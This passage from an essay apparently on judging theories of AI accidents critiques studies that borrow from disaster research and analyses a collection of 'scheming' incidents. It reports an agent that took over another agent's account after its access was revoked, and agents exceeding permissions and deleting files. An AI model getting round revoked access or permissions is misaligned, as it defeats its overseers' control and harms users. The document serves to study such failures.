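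The criticism of the high-reliability cases is stronger. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good records do not contradict Perrow's theory.

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that few people have tested the theory on a full range of outcomes. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship between a refinery's resources, which Wolf links to coupling, and its reliability. This is the right kind of sample because it does not consist only of disasters. But a refinery short of money may also have more ordinary breakdowns, so the result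 could have a cause other than Perrow's mechanism. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to measure complexity in software in response to complaints that the theory's definitions were imprecise.

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, writes that the core arguments have been remarkably stable over the years and that the debate stalled early. A debate is likely to stall when neither side has said what would change its mind.

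### Applying the theories to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy made an early attempt to apply both theories to AI, when the AI Incident Database held 92 incidents. They adopted earlier researchers' way of reconciling the two theories, in which a reliable organization slowly drifts from its written procedures until a sudden demand overwhelms it. This account fits both a long safe record and a disaster, so it is harder to refute than either theory alone.

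Their practical framework is easier to test. An analyst rates an AI system's coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and also considers how quickly its outputs take effect, how often people check it, and how easily they can correct it. The strongest point in the framework's favor is that analysts can rate a system before it fails. Researchers could rate every system on a government register and compare the ratings with failure rates a year later. They would first have to check that raters agree, since Williams and Yampolskiy concede that a process may look complex to a novice but simple to an expert.

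Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same pressures that preceded three earlier disasters. The last column of the table lists suggested comparison cases for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Historical case | Proposed AI counterpart | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: a launch schedule that had slipped several times | Competition between companies and between the US and China | Launches under similar pressure that managers postponed |
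| False assurance from past success | Challenger: safe flights with damaged seals | Treating passed benchmarks and uneventful releases as proof of safety | Long safe records after which standards stayed high |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: known anomalies that never reached people able to act | Safety researchers' concerns that may not reach those who decide on releases | Companies with similar divisions where warnings got through |
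| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies that write and enforce their own safety policies | Other aircraft certified in the same way without such crashes |

Their best defense is that they are candid about what the cases can show. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and they say the cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". This makes the cases a sound choice for studying mechanisms, but weaker support for the broader claim that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined. If that is right, the dynamics may be too common to explain why some organizations have disasters and others do not.

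Three Mile Island also can't help us choose between the theories or test either one, because it fits both. Perrow reads it as a system accident, and Barkett and colleagues read it as normalized deviance. They call the two readings complementary, which may be true.

They do propose a real test, using the revision histories of AI companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive. But competitors move so often that a change could easily follow one of their moves by chance. If rivals release models at random times, once every two weeks on average, about 88% of dates fall within 30 days after a release. Researchers would therefore have to compare the revision dates with randomly chosen dates. They would also need coders to judge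 the language without knowing when each version appeared.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying the testimony of safety researchers who left AI companies. People who resign over safety are a selected group, so a fair study would also interview colleagues who stayed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six "unlearned lessons" from a wider range of disasters. Organizations misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and shift responsibility onto operators. The AI counterparts include treating benchmark scores as safety, shipping products before fixing known problems, and blaming the "human in the loop".

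Some say that the dangers behind major disasters were usually well known beforehand. But known dangers are also common when nothing goes wrong. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle program had just over 4,000 critical components and over 3,000 waivers that allowed them to fly despite unresolved problems. Investigators of almost any shuttle accident would therefore have had a good chance of finding a waiver, whether or not it contributed.

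The paper's best defense is that it also includes a success. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering to keep complex services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime is acceptable and delay new features if a service exceeds it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practice depends on leaders' commitment. The example also shares a weakness with the high-reliability cases, because staying online is already in the company's interest and preventing harm to outsiders may not be.

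One of their examples comes close to a comparison. They report that since the US Navy introduced a special safety program for submarine hulls, the only covered vessel lost was the USS Scorpion, after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. To judge whether the rush mattered, a researcher would need to know how many other submarines had shortened overhauls and returned safely. For AI, a researcher would similarly use documents written before each of many product launches to rate how rushed it was, then compare the rushed launches with the others.

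### Products that change under the same name

A theory that has passed a test can become false when the product changes. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a variant of an existing aircraft, although Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing cited the software's good performance in a military tanker, but the version in the MAX differed in important ways.

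AI products change much faster. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) studied incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. In those five months, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Two incidents tagged "Claude" could therefore involve different models.

Before testing a theory, the researcher should specify the versions, tools, permissions and period it covers, and decide which changes would put a product outside that scope. Otherwise, they can excuse any failed prediction by saying the product was a new version.

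### From small harms to catastrophes

Most recorded AI incidents do limited damage, and a catastrophe is not always a larger version of the same thing. Perrow's discussion of Bhopal shows why. The 1984 leak at a chemical plant in that Indian city killed thousands of people because many conditions came together, including a large amount of toxic gas, the right wind, and people living nearby who had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions were absent each time.

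A theory of leaks would have explained those 17 releases but not Bhopal. The releases are also compatible with a chance of catastrophe of up to about 16% per release, so they do not show that catastrophes are very unlikely. Similarly, a theory of why agents exceed their permissions may explain deleted files, but to extend it to an electricity grid failure, a researcher would need evidence about what the agent could reach, how quickly the damage would spread, and who could stop it.

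### Collections built to find one behavior

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or shock, and included a picture or a link to a chat. A fast language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9.

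| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The 698 incidents include "scheming-related" behavior, which may be covert or misaligned without being both. Most are borderline, since 516 score exactly 5, the cutoff for inclusion. Only one scores 8, and none scores 9. Raising the cutoff to 6 would leave 182 incidents.

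The scores also have a reliability problem. The model was tested on only 52 posts, too few to detect a low error rate, and even a low rate would matter here. Its agreement with the human consensus on those posts was .77, slightly better than the .70 between two human experts. But genuine cases are so rare in the full set that if the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 it passed would be false.

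Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the posts left after screening rose only by a factor of 1.7, so more talk about scheming probably does not explain the whole increase. But models may not have become more inclined to scheme. If people used agents three times as much and were 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of a problem, incidents would rise by a factor of 4.8 with no change in the models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for total use, searched only X, and often cannot tell scheming from malfunction.

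The collection is good evidence that certain behaviors occur outside the laboratory. In one case, an agent whose access to a chat service had been revoked took over another agent's account to keep posting. But it cannot test whether scheming explains agent failures better than ordinary error, because the scoring rules exclude cases where error is at least as plausible as scheming. Even so, one of its examples matches the DataTalks.Club deletion, which the operator may have approved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that limited ability may be a better explanation for such deletions.

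A fairer test would use a random sample of sessions in which a restriction blocked an agent. Reviewers would record whether the agent stopped, asked for permission or found a way around the restriction, and whether it told the user. Only a company with session logs could supply that sample.

### Questions for judging a published theory

A theory that does badly on the first three questions may still be a useful hypothesis, but nobody has tested it yet.

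1. Which cases suggested the theory, and has anyone tested it on different ones?
2. Did the researchers write down their predictions before they saw the test cases?
3. Which result would have counted against the theory, and could these data have produced it?
4. How did the researchers choose their cases, and which ones did they reject?
5. Did they look at systems that had the suspected condition but did not fail?
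6. Would failures with that condition have been more likely to reach the collection?
7. Could someone who did not know the outcome identify the condition from the records?
8. Does another theory fit the same cases, and where would its predictions differ?
9. Does the conclusion survive a different cutoff, a different coder, or the removal of the largest source?
10. Which product versions, settings and dates does the theory cover?
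11. Does it make claims about harms more severe than any in the data?
12. What was the collection built to find, and what did its rules exclude?
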